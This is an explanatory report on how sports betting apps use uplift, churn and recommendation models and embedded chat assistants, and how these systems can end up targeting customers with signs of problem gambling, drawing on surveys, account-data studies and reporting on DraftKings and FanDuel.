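# How AI personalization in sports betting apps should treat customers showing signs of problem gambling

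## What problem gambling is and how betting apps make money

A sports betting app lets customers bet on sporting events from their phones, at odds set by a licensed betting company. Britain, Australia and most American states allow such apps. The company records everything each customer deposits, stakes, wins and loses, and its software uses that record to decide who gets a free bet, which bet appears first on the screen and whom to try to win back after a quiet week. The same record can show that a customer is losing control of their gambling. Betting companies, regulators and, more recently, the firms whose language models run chat assistants inside the apps face the question of how the software should respond.

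### Problem gambling and its signs

Problem gambling is gambling that disrupts or damages a person's life, regardless of the amount of money involved. Researchers usually measure it with the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), nine questions about the past twelve months. Four cover behavior: betting more than one can afford to lose, needing larger stakes for the same excitement, going back to win lost money, and borrowing or selling things to gamble. The other five cover consequences: money problems, health problems (including stress), criticism from other people, guilt, and feeling that one may have a problem. Each answer scores from 0 ("never") to 3 ("almost always"), so totals run from 0 to 27. The *Gambling Survey for Great Britain*, the official yearly survey from the regulator, the Gambling Commission, treats 1 to 2 as low risk, 3 to 7 as moderate risk and 8 or more as problem gambling.

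The score depends as much on how many problems a person reports as on how often each one occurs. Someone who answers "sometimes" to all nine questions scores 9 and counts as a problem gambler, but someone who almost always chases losses and bets more than they can afford, and answers "never" to everything else, scores 6 and does not count as one.

The clinical diagnosis is gambling disorder. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5, lists nine criteria for it and requires at least four within a year. The criteria overlap with the PGSI but add signs such as repeated failed attempts to cut down or stop, gambling to escape distress, and lying to hide the gambling. A clinician makes the diagnosis, and neither a questionnaire score nor a pattern in account data amounts to one.

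The signs of problem gambling that matter for a betting app are those that show up in a customer's account or messages. Chasing losses means betting again, often with more money, to recover what one has just lost, and it appears in an account as a run of bets that grow after each loss. Stakes can also rise more slowly, over weeks or months. Repeated deposits, such as several in one evening as the balance keeps hitting zero, appear in neither the PGSI nor the DSM-5, but the company is best placed to see them. Failed attempts to stop show up when a customer sets a limit and soon raises it, or takes a break and returns as soon as it ends. Borrowing is mostly invisible unless a customer mentions it. Customers do mention such things, and one might tell a support agent or chatbot that they have to win the rent back, that the money came from a loan, or that their partner thinks they have quit.

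These harms are not rare among people who gamble. In the Commission's 2025 survey, 5.9% of past-year gamblers had lied to family about their gambling at least occasionally, 5.8% had used savings or borrowed money, and 6.4% had cut spending on everyday items. Of all participants, 11.3% reported thinking about or attempting suicide in the past year, and 4.6% of that group linked it to their gambling. The Commission does not extrapolate this last figure to the population, because answers about suicide vary so much with how the question is asked.

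### How many people it affects

The 2025 survey estimated that 2.4% of adults in Great Britain, or about 1.3 million people, were problem gamblers (95% confidence interval 1.9% to 2.8%). Another 3.5% were at moderate risk. The problem gambling rate was 4.0% among people who had gambled in the past year and 10.4% among gamblers aged 18 to 24. In England, the rate was 4.5% in the most deprived areas, compared with 1.2% in the least deprived.

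Other official estimates are much lower. The NHS Health Survey for England found about 1% in 2024, as SBC News (2026) reported, while the Commission's own survey for that year found 2.7%. Most of the argument over British gambling statistics is about this gap. In *Three Experiments on the Causes of Differences in Estimates of Gambling*, Sturgis, Kuha and colleagues (2025) tested some possible causes with 6,745 members of a standing survey panel. They randomly varied whether the invitation mentioned gambling, whether people answered online or to a telephone interviewer, and whether the list of gambling activities was short and old or long and up to date. The longer list made no significant difference to PGSI results. Mentioning gambling raised the share of people who reported gambling by 4 percentage points, presumably because people who gamble found the topic more interesting. The interviewer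 had the largest effect, as the share scoring 1 or more on the PGSI was 4.4 points higher online than by telephone, an increase of almost half.

So the Commission's survey probably includes too many gamblers, and the health survey probably records too few admissions because it sends an interviewer to the home. The Commission attributes "a good part" of the gap to the interviewer, which seems right but doesn't explain all of it. In the health survey, 5% of adults scored 1 or more on the PGSI. Raising that by half, as the telephone experiment implies, gives 7.5%, still well below the Commission's 2025 total of 13.7%. The true correction may be smaller, because health survey respondents fill in the PGSI themselves with the interviewer nearby. Low response to the Commission's survey is the most likely cause of the rest of the gap.

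The dispute continues. In November 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, the statistics watchdog, judged that the Commission had met six of its nine recommendations on the survey, and the industry analyst Dan Waugh accused the Commission of having "stubbornly resisted" calls for a warning about overstatement, according to iGaming Business' *Gambling Commission 'stubbornly resisted' survey warnings says analyst* (2026). Tupikova (2026) reported in *Gambling Commission GSGB* that the Commission's next release, in early December, carried a warning that the survey may overestimate participation. A reasonable range for problem gambling in Britain is 1% to 2.4% of adults, though the upper end is more doubtful than the confidence interval suggests.

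The available figures for Australia and the United States measure different things, and none is directly comparable with the British ones. *AI and interactive gambling* (2026), a report by the Australian communications regulator, ACMA, cites a parliamentary finding that Australians lose more per person to online gambling than people in any other country. It also cites a 2024 survey in which about a third of adults had gambled online in the past year. Coyne's *American Moneyline* (2026) cites an Australian estimate that 7.7% of regular gamblers, not of all adults, were high-risk.

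Coyne also reports American research based on spending. In states that legalized sports betting, the share of residents whose spending passed a "problem gambling" threshold rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. According to 2023 figures from the National Council on Problem Gambling, cited on the advocacy page *Sports Betting Addiction Statistics*, up to 16% of people who bet on sports by phone or computer have gambling disorder and a further 13% show some signs of it. These percentages are secondhand and look high, but like the British results, they suggest that problem gambling is several times more common among an app's customers than in the general population.

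### Margin

A betting company makes money by offering slightly worse prices than the true chances justify. In an interview quoted by ACMA, Niall Keating, a technology manager at Sportsbet, Australia's largest online betting company, said the company works out the probability, "then we apply a margin and sell that price".

In a tennis match between two equal players, each has a 50% chance of winning. Fair odds would be 2.00, meaning a winning £10 bet returns £20, including the stake. The app instead offers 1.91 on both players, so a £10 bet returns £19.10 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of £9.55. The company expects to keep the remaining 45p, or 4.5% of the stake, which is called its margin.

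A parlay is one bet that pays only if several predictions all come true. British apps call it an accumulator or bet builder, and Australian apps call it a multi. If a customer combines four even-chance matches priced at 1.91 each, the app multiplies the prices and offers about 13.3. The chance of winning all four is 1 in 16, so the average return on a £10 bet is £8.32. The company's margin rises from 4.5% on a single match to 16.8% on the parlay because its cut compounds with each match. When the predictions are all about one match, they also affect one another (if the favorite wins, its striker has probably scored), so the company sets one price for the whole bundle, and customers have little to check it against.

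In-play betting can increase customers' losses by letting them bet more often. In-play bets are placed on a match already under way, often on something that settles within minutes, such as the next corner. A customer who stakes £10 once on the result at a 4.5% margin loses 45p on average. One who stakes £10 on each of twenty in-play events loses £9 on average, even if the margin is no worse. Quick settlement also leaves time to chase a loss before the match ends. ACMA notes that automated pricing now lets companies offer odds on a growing number of events within a game.

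### Whose money it is

The best public evidence on where betting revenue comes from is an analysis of account records by Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*. Seven companies, with 85.5% of Britain's online betting market between them, supplied a year of transactions to June 2019 from 139,152 accounts. Across all betting the companies kept 8.7% of stakes, nearly twice the margin on the tennis match, and parlays presumably explain part of the difference. For sports betting alone, with customers ranked by how much they staked in the year, the results were these:

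| Customers | Share of all stakes | Share of company revenue | Least staked in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 56.9% | 34.9% | £19,629 |
| Top 5% | 79.8% | 64.8% | £3,396 |
| Top 20% | 94.5% | 87.8% | £512 |

The biggest bettors lose a smaller share of each pound they stake than other customers do, which is why the top 1% supply more than half the stakes but only a third of the revenue. Across all forms of gambling, the bottom half of customers brought in 0.51% of revenue. A customer in the top 20% may lose fairly little, since £512 staked over a year implies a loss of around £45. But Forrest and McHale judged that typical spending among the top 1% across all gambling would be hard for many British households to sustain.

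Most betting apps also sell casino games. Customers who only bet spent £135 a year on average, while those who also played casino-style games spent £602. The latter were a quarter of customers but brought in more than half of revenue, which gives companies an incentive to move football bettors on to slots. That incentive has probably grown. In 2025/26 British online casino revenue rose 14.8% to £5.7 billion while online betting revenue fell 6.6%, according to *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (Tupikova, 2026). The Gambling Commission found that online casino games and slots were associated with a PGSI score of 8 or more, after allowing for how much else people gambled, but online sports betting was not.

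None of this shows how much revenue comes from people with gambling problems, though politicians often treat it as if it does. In a December 2025 debate, an MP repeated a House of Lords committee's often-quoted claim that 60% of profits come from the 5% of customers who are problem gamblers or at risk (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Forrest and McHale's top 5% produce a similar percentage, but their data don't include PGSI scores or customers' losses on other sites or in casinos. They also cite research in which only 7% to 12% of people who exceeded suggested safe spending limits experienced harm.

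Estimates of how much gambling spending comes from problem gamblers vary widely. The systematic review *Gambling consumption and harm* describes a Finnish survey in which the 2.8% with problem gambling accounted for 18.8% of spending. Only 29% of the highest spenders were problem gamblers. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type* cites a Norwegian study that attributed 17% of legal turnover and 46% of turnover at foreign sites to the 2.1% with problem gambling. The advocacy page *Half Of Sports Betting Revenue Comes From Problem Gamblers* cites a Connecticut study that put problem gamblers' share of sports betting revenue at about half.

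The highest official estimate of problem gamblers' share of revenue comes from France's gambling regulator, ANJ (2026), which receives account data from every licensed company and scores each player on 23 indicators. It checked this method against the questionnaire from which the PGSI derives. In the second half of 2025, ANJ classed 8.7% of registered players as very likely problem gamblers, and they generated 60% of revenue. It counted 600,000 such players, whereas the companies had identified 89,000 in 2025. Because the indicators include financial transactions and gambling activity, heavy spenders are more likely to score high, which raises the revenue share by an unknown amount. ANJ warns against reading the result as a prevalence rate.

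Surveys have the opposite weakness because people do not know what they lose. Forrest and McHale describe a study in which researchers asked 514 customers of an Australian betting site for their results over the past thirty days and compared the answers with the account records. Only 4.1% of the customers came within 10% of the correct figure. The evidence suggests that people with gambling problems supply a share of revenue far above their share of customers, somewhere between a sixth and well over half of revenue depending on the country, the product and the method. Even a sixth of revenue gives a betting company a financial reason to keep them betting.

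### What acts on one customer

Customers can limit their own gambling in several ways. A deposit limit caps how much a customer can pay into the account in a day, week or month. A time-out locks the account for a short period the customer picks, typically between a day and a few weeks. Self-exclusion is a binding request to be barred from gambling for a longer set time, with one company or, under schemes such as Britain's GamStop, with every licensed online company. Few people use any of these. Coyne cites an Australian company where 0.8% of 200,000 customers had set a deposit limit and 0.45% had excluded themselves.

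The company controls everything else that acts on the customer. Suppose someone loses £300 over a weekend and then stays away until Thursday. A churn model, which predicts who is about to stop betting, may mark the account as likely to lapse. Another model may compute an uplift score, an estimate of how much more this customer will lose if sent an offer (a free bet, bonus or boosted price) than if not. A messaging system chooses when and how to send the offer. When the customer opens the app, a recommendation engine selects the bets shown on the first screen. Rules or another model also check the customer's deposits and stakes for signs of problem gambling, and may put a risk flag on the account. If the company has an offer block, the flag then stops the marketing. In some apps, the customer can now also ask an embedded assistant, a chatbot built on a language model, what to bet on next,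 or tell it about the £300 loss.

ACMA found gambling companies using AI to personalize promotions, choose which bets to display, run chatbots and detect harmful gambling. Sportsbet already offers its members an assistant for some racing events. It is harder to establish how these systems connect within each company because betting companies are reluctant to disclose it. ACMA had to rely on investor presentations, interviews with executives, journalism and academic research.

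## How betting companies choose who gets offers and messages

A free bet costs a betting company money, and most customers will never lose enough to repay it. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported on a study of more than 700,000 people in which the median customer deposited $136 over five years. In Defector's *Why I Got Out Of The Gambling Business* (2026), an anonymous industry insider sorted gamblers into "valuable and not valuable" and said the second group take the welcome promotion and disappear. Companies therefore try to predict who will repay an offer. They can use a simple rule, such as giving a free bet to anyone who staked £100 last month, or fit a model to account data to make a prediction for each customer.

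### From account data to an offer

Software summarizes each customer's account record, including logins and messages opened, as a row of numbers that it updates every day or week. The model's inputs are these numbers, which typically include the days since the last bet, the net loss over the past week, the number of deposits in one evening, the share of stakes that went on parlays, and how often the customer has accepted earlier offers.

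The company wants to estimate how much an offer will change a customer's losses. It cannot observe this directly, because each customer either gets the offer in a given week or does not. The usual solution is an experiment in which the company sends the offer to a random half of its customers for a few weeks and withholds it from the rest. Analysts then fit one model to predict losses among customers who got the offer and another for those who did not. For any other customer, they run both models and take the difference. A company that skips the random split and trains on its past campaigns gets a worse estimate, because its marketing staff sent those offers to customers they already thought promising.

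Subtracting the cost of the offer gives the uplift score in the form a company can act on:

uplift = expected loss with the offer − expected loss without it − cost of the offer

Both expected losses cover the customer's own money over a fixed period, say a week. Suppose the offer is a £10 free bet at odds of 2.0, with a 5% margin, and the company does not return the stake. Odds of 2.0 at that margin imply a 47.5% chance of winning (0.475 × 2.0 = 0.95). A winning free bet pays the customer £10, so the offer costs the company £4.75 on average. Here is what it earns from three invented customers:

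| Customer's response | Extra stakes | Margin | Extra expected loss | Uplift after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes a little more than usual | £20 | 5% | £1.00 | −£3.75 |
| Stakes the usual £200, offer or no offer | £0 | 5% | £0.00 | −£4.75 |
| Loses the free bet and chases on parlays | £600 | 15% | £90.00 | +£85.25 |

The customer who stakes £200 every week loses £10 a week on average, far more than the casual bettor, but has the lowest score of the three because the company would get that money without offering a gift. High scores go to people who lose more when the company prompts them, and these are not necessarily the people who lose the most.

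The company then ranks its customers by score and sends the offer to everyone above zero, or works down from the top until the promotions budget runs out. Other software chooses the type of offer, the channel (email, text or app notification) and the hour. The conditions on an offer also affect its cost. In general, a free bet of F pounds at odds o and margin m costs the company F × (1 − m) × (o − 1) / o. At odds of 5.0 and a 5% margin, the £10 free bet costs £7.60. If the customer can use it only on parlays with a 15% margin, the cost at the same odds falls to £6.80, and the customer has tried the product that earns the company the most. The company records each customer's response and uses it in the next round of scoring.

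### How the score can select people at risk

The score can pick out people with a gambling problem even if the formula has no term for problem gambling and the company has no information about it. Suppose an app has 1,000 customers, 100 of them at risk, and offers each a £10 free bet. One in five at-risk customers will respond by chasing losses with £600 in parlay bets, compared with one in a hundred of the others. Customers who don't chase will stake £20 more at a 5% margin. On average, the company then gains £14.05 from each offer to an at-risk customer and loses £2.86 on each offer to anyone else.

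The data doesn't record who is at risk, so the model cannot use that difference directly. But suppose that 60 of the 100 customers at risk made several deposits in one evening last week, and only 45 of the other 900 did. The average uplift is £6.80 among these 105 customers and −£2.10 among the remaining 895. A model fitted to an earlier experiment will associate repeated deposits with high uplift, so the company will send the free bet to the 105. Customers at risk make up 10% of the app's customers but 57% of the people who get the offer.

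The sign in this example could also be stakes that grow after each loss, or a sudden move from single bets to parlays, instead of repeated deposits. Any sign of problem gambling will raise the score if it also predicts extra losses. If a chase brings in £90 and the offer costs £4.75, the chance of a chase only has to pass 5.3% for the company to expect to profit from targeting a customer who would otherwise ignore the offer.

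All of this assumes that customers at risk respond more strongly to offers than others. Surveys suggest they do. One study in the systematic review *What is the impact of sports-related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?* (2025) found that people experiencing gambling harm were significantly more likely than others to report that direct marketing had prompted unplanned spending. *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (Rockloff, Browne and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 1,813 Australian sports bettors that linked taking up offers to impulse betting among higher-risk gamblers. These are self-reports, and the link could run in the other direction, since companies may send more offers to people who already bet heavily. The assumption is probably right on average. Confirming it would require results from a randomized trial of offers, broken down by PGSI score, and no betting company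 appears to have published any.

Counting losses over a longer period would make the model send fewer offers in borderline cases, but it would still select mostly the same customers. The period matters because a company that drives its customers into crisis loses them. FanDuel, one of the two largest American betting companies, wrote in its *Response to Senator Blumenthal and Representatives Foushee and Tonko's Request for Information* (2026) that it wants players to enjoy the app "for months and years to come". Suppose the customer who chased with £600 would otherwise have lost £5 a week for a year. Self-exclusion would then cost the company £260, and the free bet would not be worth sending if the chance of self-exclusion were above about one in three. At the Australian company that Coyne described, 0.45% of customers excluded themselves. People who chase surely do so more often, but it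 would have to be some seventy times more often before the free bet stopped being worth sending.

Protection therefore has to come from outside the score, through a risk flag and an offer block.

### The DraftKings casino model

The most detailed public account of such a score in use is a New York Times report on DraftKings, FanDuel's main rival, published on September 19, 2026 and quoted at length in Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026). Jayden Butts, a former data analyst at DraftKings, told the Times that data scientists had trained a model on historical data and that his job was to test it on real customers. Each week the software calculated a score from each customer's recent activity. Staff called the score "elasticity", after the economists' term for how strongly demand responds to a change in price. Customers with below-average scores were classed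 as "inelastic" and were supposed to get fewer incentives. Butts described the main question as "Is this person going to give us more than we're giving them?" If the answer was yes, the company would "open the floodgates". In the terms used above, the company was looking for customers whose uplift was greater than zero.

A 2023 DraftKings model ranked online casino customers, not sports bettors, by how much they were expected to lose per promotion, according to Tupikova (2026) in *NYT: DraftKings Scored Customers by Expected Losses and Shelved a Harm Model*. Casino games bring in a third of DraftKings' revenue, according to the Times, although the company offers them in only a fraction of the places where it operates. The account does not establish that DraftKings scores sports bettors the same way, but the method is not specific to casino games, and a casino bonus can reach someone who opened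 an account to bet on football. About a quarter of the British online betting customers whom Forrest and McHale studied also played casino-style games.

Two other former employees told the Times that they had raised concerns that this kind of targeting could exploit problem gamblers. They said they were told not to put any protections in place. DraftKings also shelved models meant to predict which customers would develop a gambling problem.

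Lori Kalani, DraftKings' chief responsible gambling officer, replied that the tools were no different from the ones other companies use to market their products. Kalani is right about the method, since a supermarket that sends coupons only to shoppers who would otherwise stay away is making the same calculation. But the shopper gets groceries for the extra spending, while the gambler gets, at best, entertainment. Kalani also said that customers who bet within their means bet for fun. That is a fair defense of offers to people who do bet within their means, but nothing in Butts's description suggests that the score took this into account.

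In a November 2026 reply to three Democratic lawmakers, DraftKings denied targeting customers who were likely to lose but withheld loss and revenue figures, according to Tupikova (2026), in *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors*. Mitic (2026), in *DraftKings Rejects VIP Targeting Claims in Congress Reply*, adds that the company described limits on its use of AI and said that its VIP program does not target problem gamblers. Legal Sports Report's *DraftKings CEO* quotes a narrower denial from chief executive Jason Robins, who said that DraftKings does not use AI that learns the language of addiction, and that if it ever used AI to choose which products to show, the purpose would be ease of use. Because Robins was talking about products on a screen, his denial leaves open how the company decides who gets a bonus.

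The employees' account and the company's denial could both be true, because a model with no variable for problem gambling can still send problem gamblers most of the offers. The public evidence consists of testimony from former employees, some of it on the record, and the company's answers. The testimony is good evidence that the model existed and was tested, because it is specific and the company defended the tools as ordinary marketing. It is much weaker evidence of how many people at risk received offers because of the model. A proposed class action, covered in Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges*, goes further and accuses the company of using AI to identify vulnerable gamblers, but this has not been proven. In Britain, a recovering gambling addict took Sky Betting to the High Court over similar profiling.

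### Churn models and win-back messages

Companies also use churn models to estimate which customers are about to stop betting. Customers drift away without cancelling, so the company first has to define stopping, for example as 30 days without a bet. Analysts then take past customers' records as of some date, mark the customers who placed no bets in the next 30 days, and fit a model that predicts the mark from the earlier data. The most useful input is usually the time since the last bet compared with the customer's usual gap between bets. Nine days without a bet is normal for someone who bets every other Saturday but a strong sign of leaving for someone who used to bet every night.

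A churn model predicts who is likely to leave, but not whether a message would bring them back, so it works best alongside an uplift estimate. For example, a customer might lose £10 a week on average and have a 60% chance of lapsing. If a free bet cuts that chance to 50%, and a customer who stays keeps betting for another 26 weeks, the company gains 10% of £260, or £26, minus the £4.75 cost of the bet. That return is higher than the same free bet earns from most active customers, and it is larger for customers who used to lose more.

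People stop betting because they are on holiday, the season has ended, a rival has better odds, they have run out of money, or they have decided to quit. Their accounts look much the same in all these cases. Failed attempts to stop are a sign of gambling disorder, so customers who have it are likely to stop betting for a while after heavy losses. A win-back system that ranks customers by their chance of leaving, weighted by past losses, will put these customers near the top of its list and message them while they are trying to stay away.

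In a study by Syvertsen and colleagues, cited by Rockloff and colleagues, people with a current or past gambling disorder reported often receiving direct marketing several times a day. Many described the messages as intrusive, tailored to them and hard to avoid while they were trying to abstain.

There is less evidence that companies target such people on purpose. In September 2026, CBS News broadcast an interview with a former FanDuel employee who, in Defector's summary, said the company used its customer data to target people who were taking a break from gambling. He also said that FanDuel did not cut off problem gamblers, and recalled colleagues who admitted knowing what they should do but added, "we don't want to slow them down". This is one person's account, and it does not include the data or the rule used to select the customers. In CBS News' *Sports betting apps prod and entice fans*,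 FanDuel and DraftKings responded that they provide tools to help addicted gamblers slow down.

FanDuel told Congress in a letter that it does not contact customers who have excluded themselves or are on a timeout, which can last from three days to a year. The former employee's claim could still be true under that policy, because customers can take a break without using a timeout. Someone who deletes the app and promises a partner to stop has not told the company, and stays on the marketing list. Few customers use the formal tools, so most attempts to stop are probably informal. FanDuel's letter also gives no rule for contacting customers after a timeout ends. Pearson (2026) reported in *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings* that Ohio regulators have proposed limiting when apps may send advertising to customers who have opted into responsible gambling tools.

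### VIP hosts and perks

Alongside the software, companies run VIP programs for their most valuable customers. Each member gets a contact, usually called a host, who texts or phones, hands out bonuses and arranges perks such as dinners, trips and tickets. No company could afford this for the median customer with $136 in deposits, but it is profitable for the top customers because revenue is so concentrated. In the British data, the top 1% of sports bettors supplied about a third of revenue. Companies use account data to decide whom to invite, and the host can then learn things that aren't in the data, such as a new job, a divorce or a bad month.

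Jake Pearson, a reporter at the American investigative newsroom ProPublica, bet on DraftKings the way a problem gambler would for ten weeks in 2026 to test what earns a VIP invitation. He lost $10,000. About a week in, he lost $1,800 on basketball in one night by chasing his losses with bigger bets. The next day he received an email welcoming him to the "DraftKings VIP Showcase", a trial run for the VIP program. *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026) also describes a notification offering to boost his profits on tennis, sent during a two-hour spree of 64 bets. About half of his bets were hands of blackjack, 500 of them in a single weekend.

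This is stronger evidence than a customer's memory because Pearson planned the behavior and kept the record. It is still only one account, and it mixes sports with casino play. The record does not show which rule triggered the email, and any new customer who staked that much may have received it. But if DraftKings checked for chasing beforehand, the check did not stop the invitation.

*He Lost Everything Betting on Sports* (Pearson, Simani and Park, 2026) describes Joe Early, who is in recovery from a gambling addiction. He staked more than $1 million in two years, lost more than $100,000 and reached DraftKings' second-highest VIP level. A representative had contacted him three times to invite him to try the program, and the perks included steak dinners and exclusive trips. DraftKings said it had sent him hundreds of responsible gambling messages. Early remembers none of them interrupting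 his betting, and suggested that one reason was "You're getting pummeled with promos at the same time." This is one customer's account, although the company's figure supports part of it. If DraftKings sent hundreds of these messages to someone who kept rising through its VIP levels, then either it sent them regardless of his behavior or they had no effect on his standing in the program.

According to FanDuel's letter, its VIP managers earn salaries that do not depend on how much their customers stake or lose. They get training every quarter on the signs of problem gambling, and every email they send includes links to the company's responsible gambling tools. Before sending an invitation, staff check that the account is in good standing and read any responsible gambling notes on it. The company considers the customer's "on-platform behavior" only after these checks.

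Paying hosts a salary instead of commission removes a motive to ignore signs of trouble. But the hosts still work for a program whose stated aims include keeping these customers from going to competitors, and the letter does not specify what behavior earns an invitation. The check also depends on the notes, so a customer who has shown every sign of chasing losses would pass if nobody had written anything down.

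Senator Richard Blumenthal's office (2026) published the letter, which FanDuel wrote in reply to questions from Blumenthal and Representatives Paul Tonko and Valerie Foushee. The lawmakers had asked how many VIP customers tried to cut back or close their accounts and received perks instead, and how many of those kept betting. They had also asked whether FanDuel ever aims VIP promotions at bettors who are on a losing streak or seem to be cutting back. In the letter, FanDuel gave no figures for the first question and did not directly answer the second. In September the lawmakers called FanDuel's responses "misleading and incomplete", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. FanDuel has the data to answer both questions, since its own systems hold records of customers' account histories and the bonuses VIP managers give them.

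In October 2026 CBS News' *Online betting companies lavish losers with rewards while capping winners* compared the perks given to people losing large sums with the treatment of successful bettors. Both practices follow from the same arithmetic. A skilled bettor who beats the odds by 3% and stakes £600 costs the company £18 on average. Offers that encourage more of that betting increase the loss, so the company does best by sending the bettor no offers and limiting their stakes. A rewards program built this way will tend to gather customers who lose heavily and keep playing, whatever its staff intend. Not all of them are problem gamblers. Some can afford their losses, and in the Finnish survey cited earlier only 29% of the highest spenders had a gambling problem. But that is ten times the rate in the survey's whole population, which is reason enough to check each customer before offering perks.

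Former customers have also sued. A Pennsylvania psychiatrist accuses DraftKings of offering her incentives after she had hinted at an addiction (Front Office Sports, *Lawsuit Says DraftKings VIP Program 'Preyed On' Gambling Addicts*). A former Jacksonville Jaguars manager who stole $22 million from the team makes a similar claim against FanDuel (Parry, 2024, *Ex-NFL employee who embezzled $22M sues FanDuel alleging it fed gambling addiction*).

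### What offers and messages do to betting

None of these accounts shows how much the messages themselves change anyone's betting. Early might have lost his $100,000 even without the steak dinners. The effect is hard to measure with surveys because of the targeting described above. If companies send more messages to people who are about to bet, messages and betting will rise together even if the messages do nothing.

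The best of the earlier studies has this weakness. In 2018 Russell and colleagues asked 98 sports bettors and 104 horse racing bettors in Australia to keep a daily record for a week and forward every message they received. According to the review *Gambling Marketing Strategies and the Internet* (2021), the sports bettors averaged 3.7 emails and 2.3 texts, and the racing bettors 6.5 emails and 4.3 texts. People who received more messages were more likely to intend to bet in the next 24 hours. Emails were associated with intentions to bet, and texts with money spent. In one study in the 2025 review, 57% of sports bettors but only 24% of racing bettors reported that direct messages had ever influenced them. People are poor judges of what influences them, so neither percentage is strong evidence.

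Rockloff and colleagues ran the first real-world experiment on the effects of direct marketing by betting companies. In July and August 2023 they recruited Australians who bet on sports or races at least once a fortnight and were willing to stop betting companies from contacting them. The researchers randomly assigned 60% to opt out of all emails, texts, notifications and calls from every company where they had an account, and to send screenshots or emails as proof. The other 40% received marketing as usual. For two weeks, everyone answered a survey every 48 hours about their bets, the money they had staked and any of ten harms from betting, such as distress.

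The analysis covered 227 people, 96 who had opted out and 131 who had not. Their average age was 45, and 52% scored 3 or more on the PGSI, so they were at much higher risk of problem gambling than gamblers in general. The table compares the two groups. Its effect column uses the transformed scale from the researchers' statistical analysis, so those numbers do not convert directly into the percentages.

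| Outcome over 48 hours | Opt-out group compared with control | Estimated effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bets | 23% fewer | −0.11 (−0.20 to −0.03) |
| Money staked | 39% less | −0.53 (−0.84 to −0.21) |
| Short-term harms | 67% fewer | −0.22 (−0.36 to −0.07) |

All three differences are statistically significant but imprecisely estimated. On the transformed scale, the interval for harms runs from about a third of the estimate to more than one and a half times the estimate.

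A larger problem is that the people who completed the opt-out may have differed from those who didn't. The researchers asked at least 247 people to opt out and excluded 151 who did not send proof, so fewer than four in ten ended up in the analysis. The control group did not have to do this. Opting out of every company and collecting screenshots is tedious, and those who finish may be more organized or keener to cut down. Suppose the people who finished would have staked $80 whether or not they opted out, and those who gave up $113, for an average of $100. Comparing the people who finished with the control group would then show a 20% drop even if the messages had no effect. With selection that strong, the true reduction in money staked would be about 24% rather than 39%.

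Problem gambling scores were similar in the two groups, with 49% of the opt-out group and 54% of the control group at moderate risk or above. Fewer of the opt-out group bet on races every week (59% against 70%), but more of them bet on sports every week (68% against 59%). None of these differences was statistically significant, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the researchers did not compare motivation to cut down, which matters most here. They could have avoided the problem by analyzing everyone as originally assigned, including those who never opted out, which would have given a smaller but fairer estimate.

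The study also has more ordinary weaknesses. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. Participants reported their own betting, which people do badly, as the study of Australian customers that Forrest and McHale describe showed. They also knew which group they were in, so those who had opted out of marketing may have felt some pressure to report less betting and fewer harms. This could help explain why harms, the most subjective measure, fell the most. Two weeks is also too short to tell whether betting stays lower.

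In the government-funded report on the project, *Direct and affiliate wagering marketing and gambling-related harm*, Hing, Rockloff and colleagues (2024) described the result as the first real-world experimental evidence that "supports a causal relationship" between direct marketing and betting, spending and harm. In the journal article two years later, they concluded more cautiously that opting out "appears to be associated with" less of all three. The later wording fits the evidence better. Messages probably do increase betting among regular gamblers, many of them at risk, since the diary study and the few other experiments on gambling advertising found effects in the same direction. The size of the effect is uncertain and could be well under the headline figures.

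The trial also tested all messages at once, so its results can't show whether a free bet affects customers differently from a reminder that a match is starting, or whether a message chosen by an uplift model affects them differently from one sent to the whole mailing list. Betting companies are much better placed to find out. Any company that trains an uplift model on a random split has already run this kind of trial on thousands of customers, using account records instead of customers' memories and losing no one over a missing screenshot. If it also asked a sample of those customers the nine PGSI questions, it could directly measure how much more an offer costs the people least able to afford it.

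## Bet suggestions and chat assistants in betting apps

After offers and messages bring customers back to the app, a recommender system chooses which bets they see first. It is the same kind of software that picks films for a streaming service's home page. The first screen has room for perhaps ten of the thousands of bets on sale. In some apps, customers can also ask a built-in assistant for betting ideas, and a few services outside the apps will place the bets too.

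### How a recommender ranks bets

The software first drops every bet the customer cannot place and keeps a few hundred candidates that seem to fit, such as bets on matches that start soon or on teams the customer has backed before. A model then estimates the chance that the customer will take each one if it appears on the screen. Companies can train the model on the app's own logs, which record the bets each customer saw, the state of the account at that moment, and whether the customer tapped a bet or staked money on it. The software ranks the candidates by a target the company has chosen, fills the screen from the top of the ranking, and adds the customer's response to the logs.

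The company might choose the chance of a tap as its target, or the money the customer is likely to stake, or the revenue it expects to keep. Suppose two candidates compete for the top slot. One is a single bet with the 4.5% margin of the earlier tennis example, and the other is a ready-made four-part parlay with the 16.8% margin that results from combining four such bets. The figures for the customer's behavior are invented:

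| | Single bet | Four-part parlay |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the customer taps it | 6% | 9% |
| Chance that the customer places it | 4% | 3% |
| Likely stake | £20 | £10 |
| Expected stakes each time the app shows it | 80p | 30p |
| Margin | 4.5% | 16.8% |
| Expected revenue each time the app shows it | 3.6p | 5.0p |

If the company ranks by taps, the parlay comes first, because its large possible payout attracts attention. If it ranks by stakes, the single bet comes first. If it ranks by revenue, the parlay comes first again, even though it brings in less than half as much in stakes. At these margins, the parlay earns more revenue whenever it draws more than 27% of the single bet's stakes. A company could also rank the bets a customer likes by price, lowest margin first, which would put the single bet first.

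The estimates change with the customer's situation. Suppose the same customer has just lost £300, and in the company's logs people in that position take long-odds bets more often and stake more on them. The model might now estimate an 8% chance of the customer placing the parlay, with a likely stake of £40, against 5% and £40 for the single bet. The expected stakes are £3.20 for the parlay and £2.00 for the single, so the parlay now ranks first under all three of the company's targets, and the expected revenue from showing it rises from 5p to 54p. As with the uplift score, this can happen without the company programming the software to look for people who are chasing losses.

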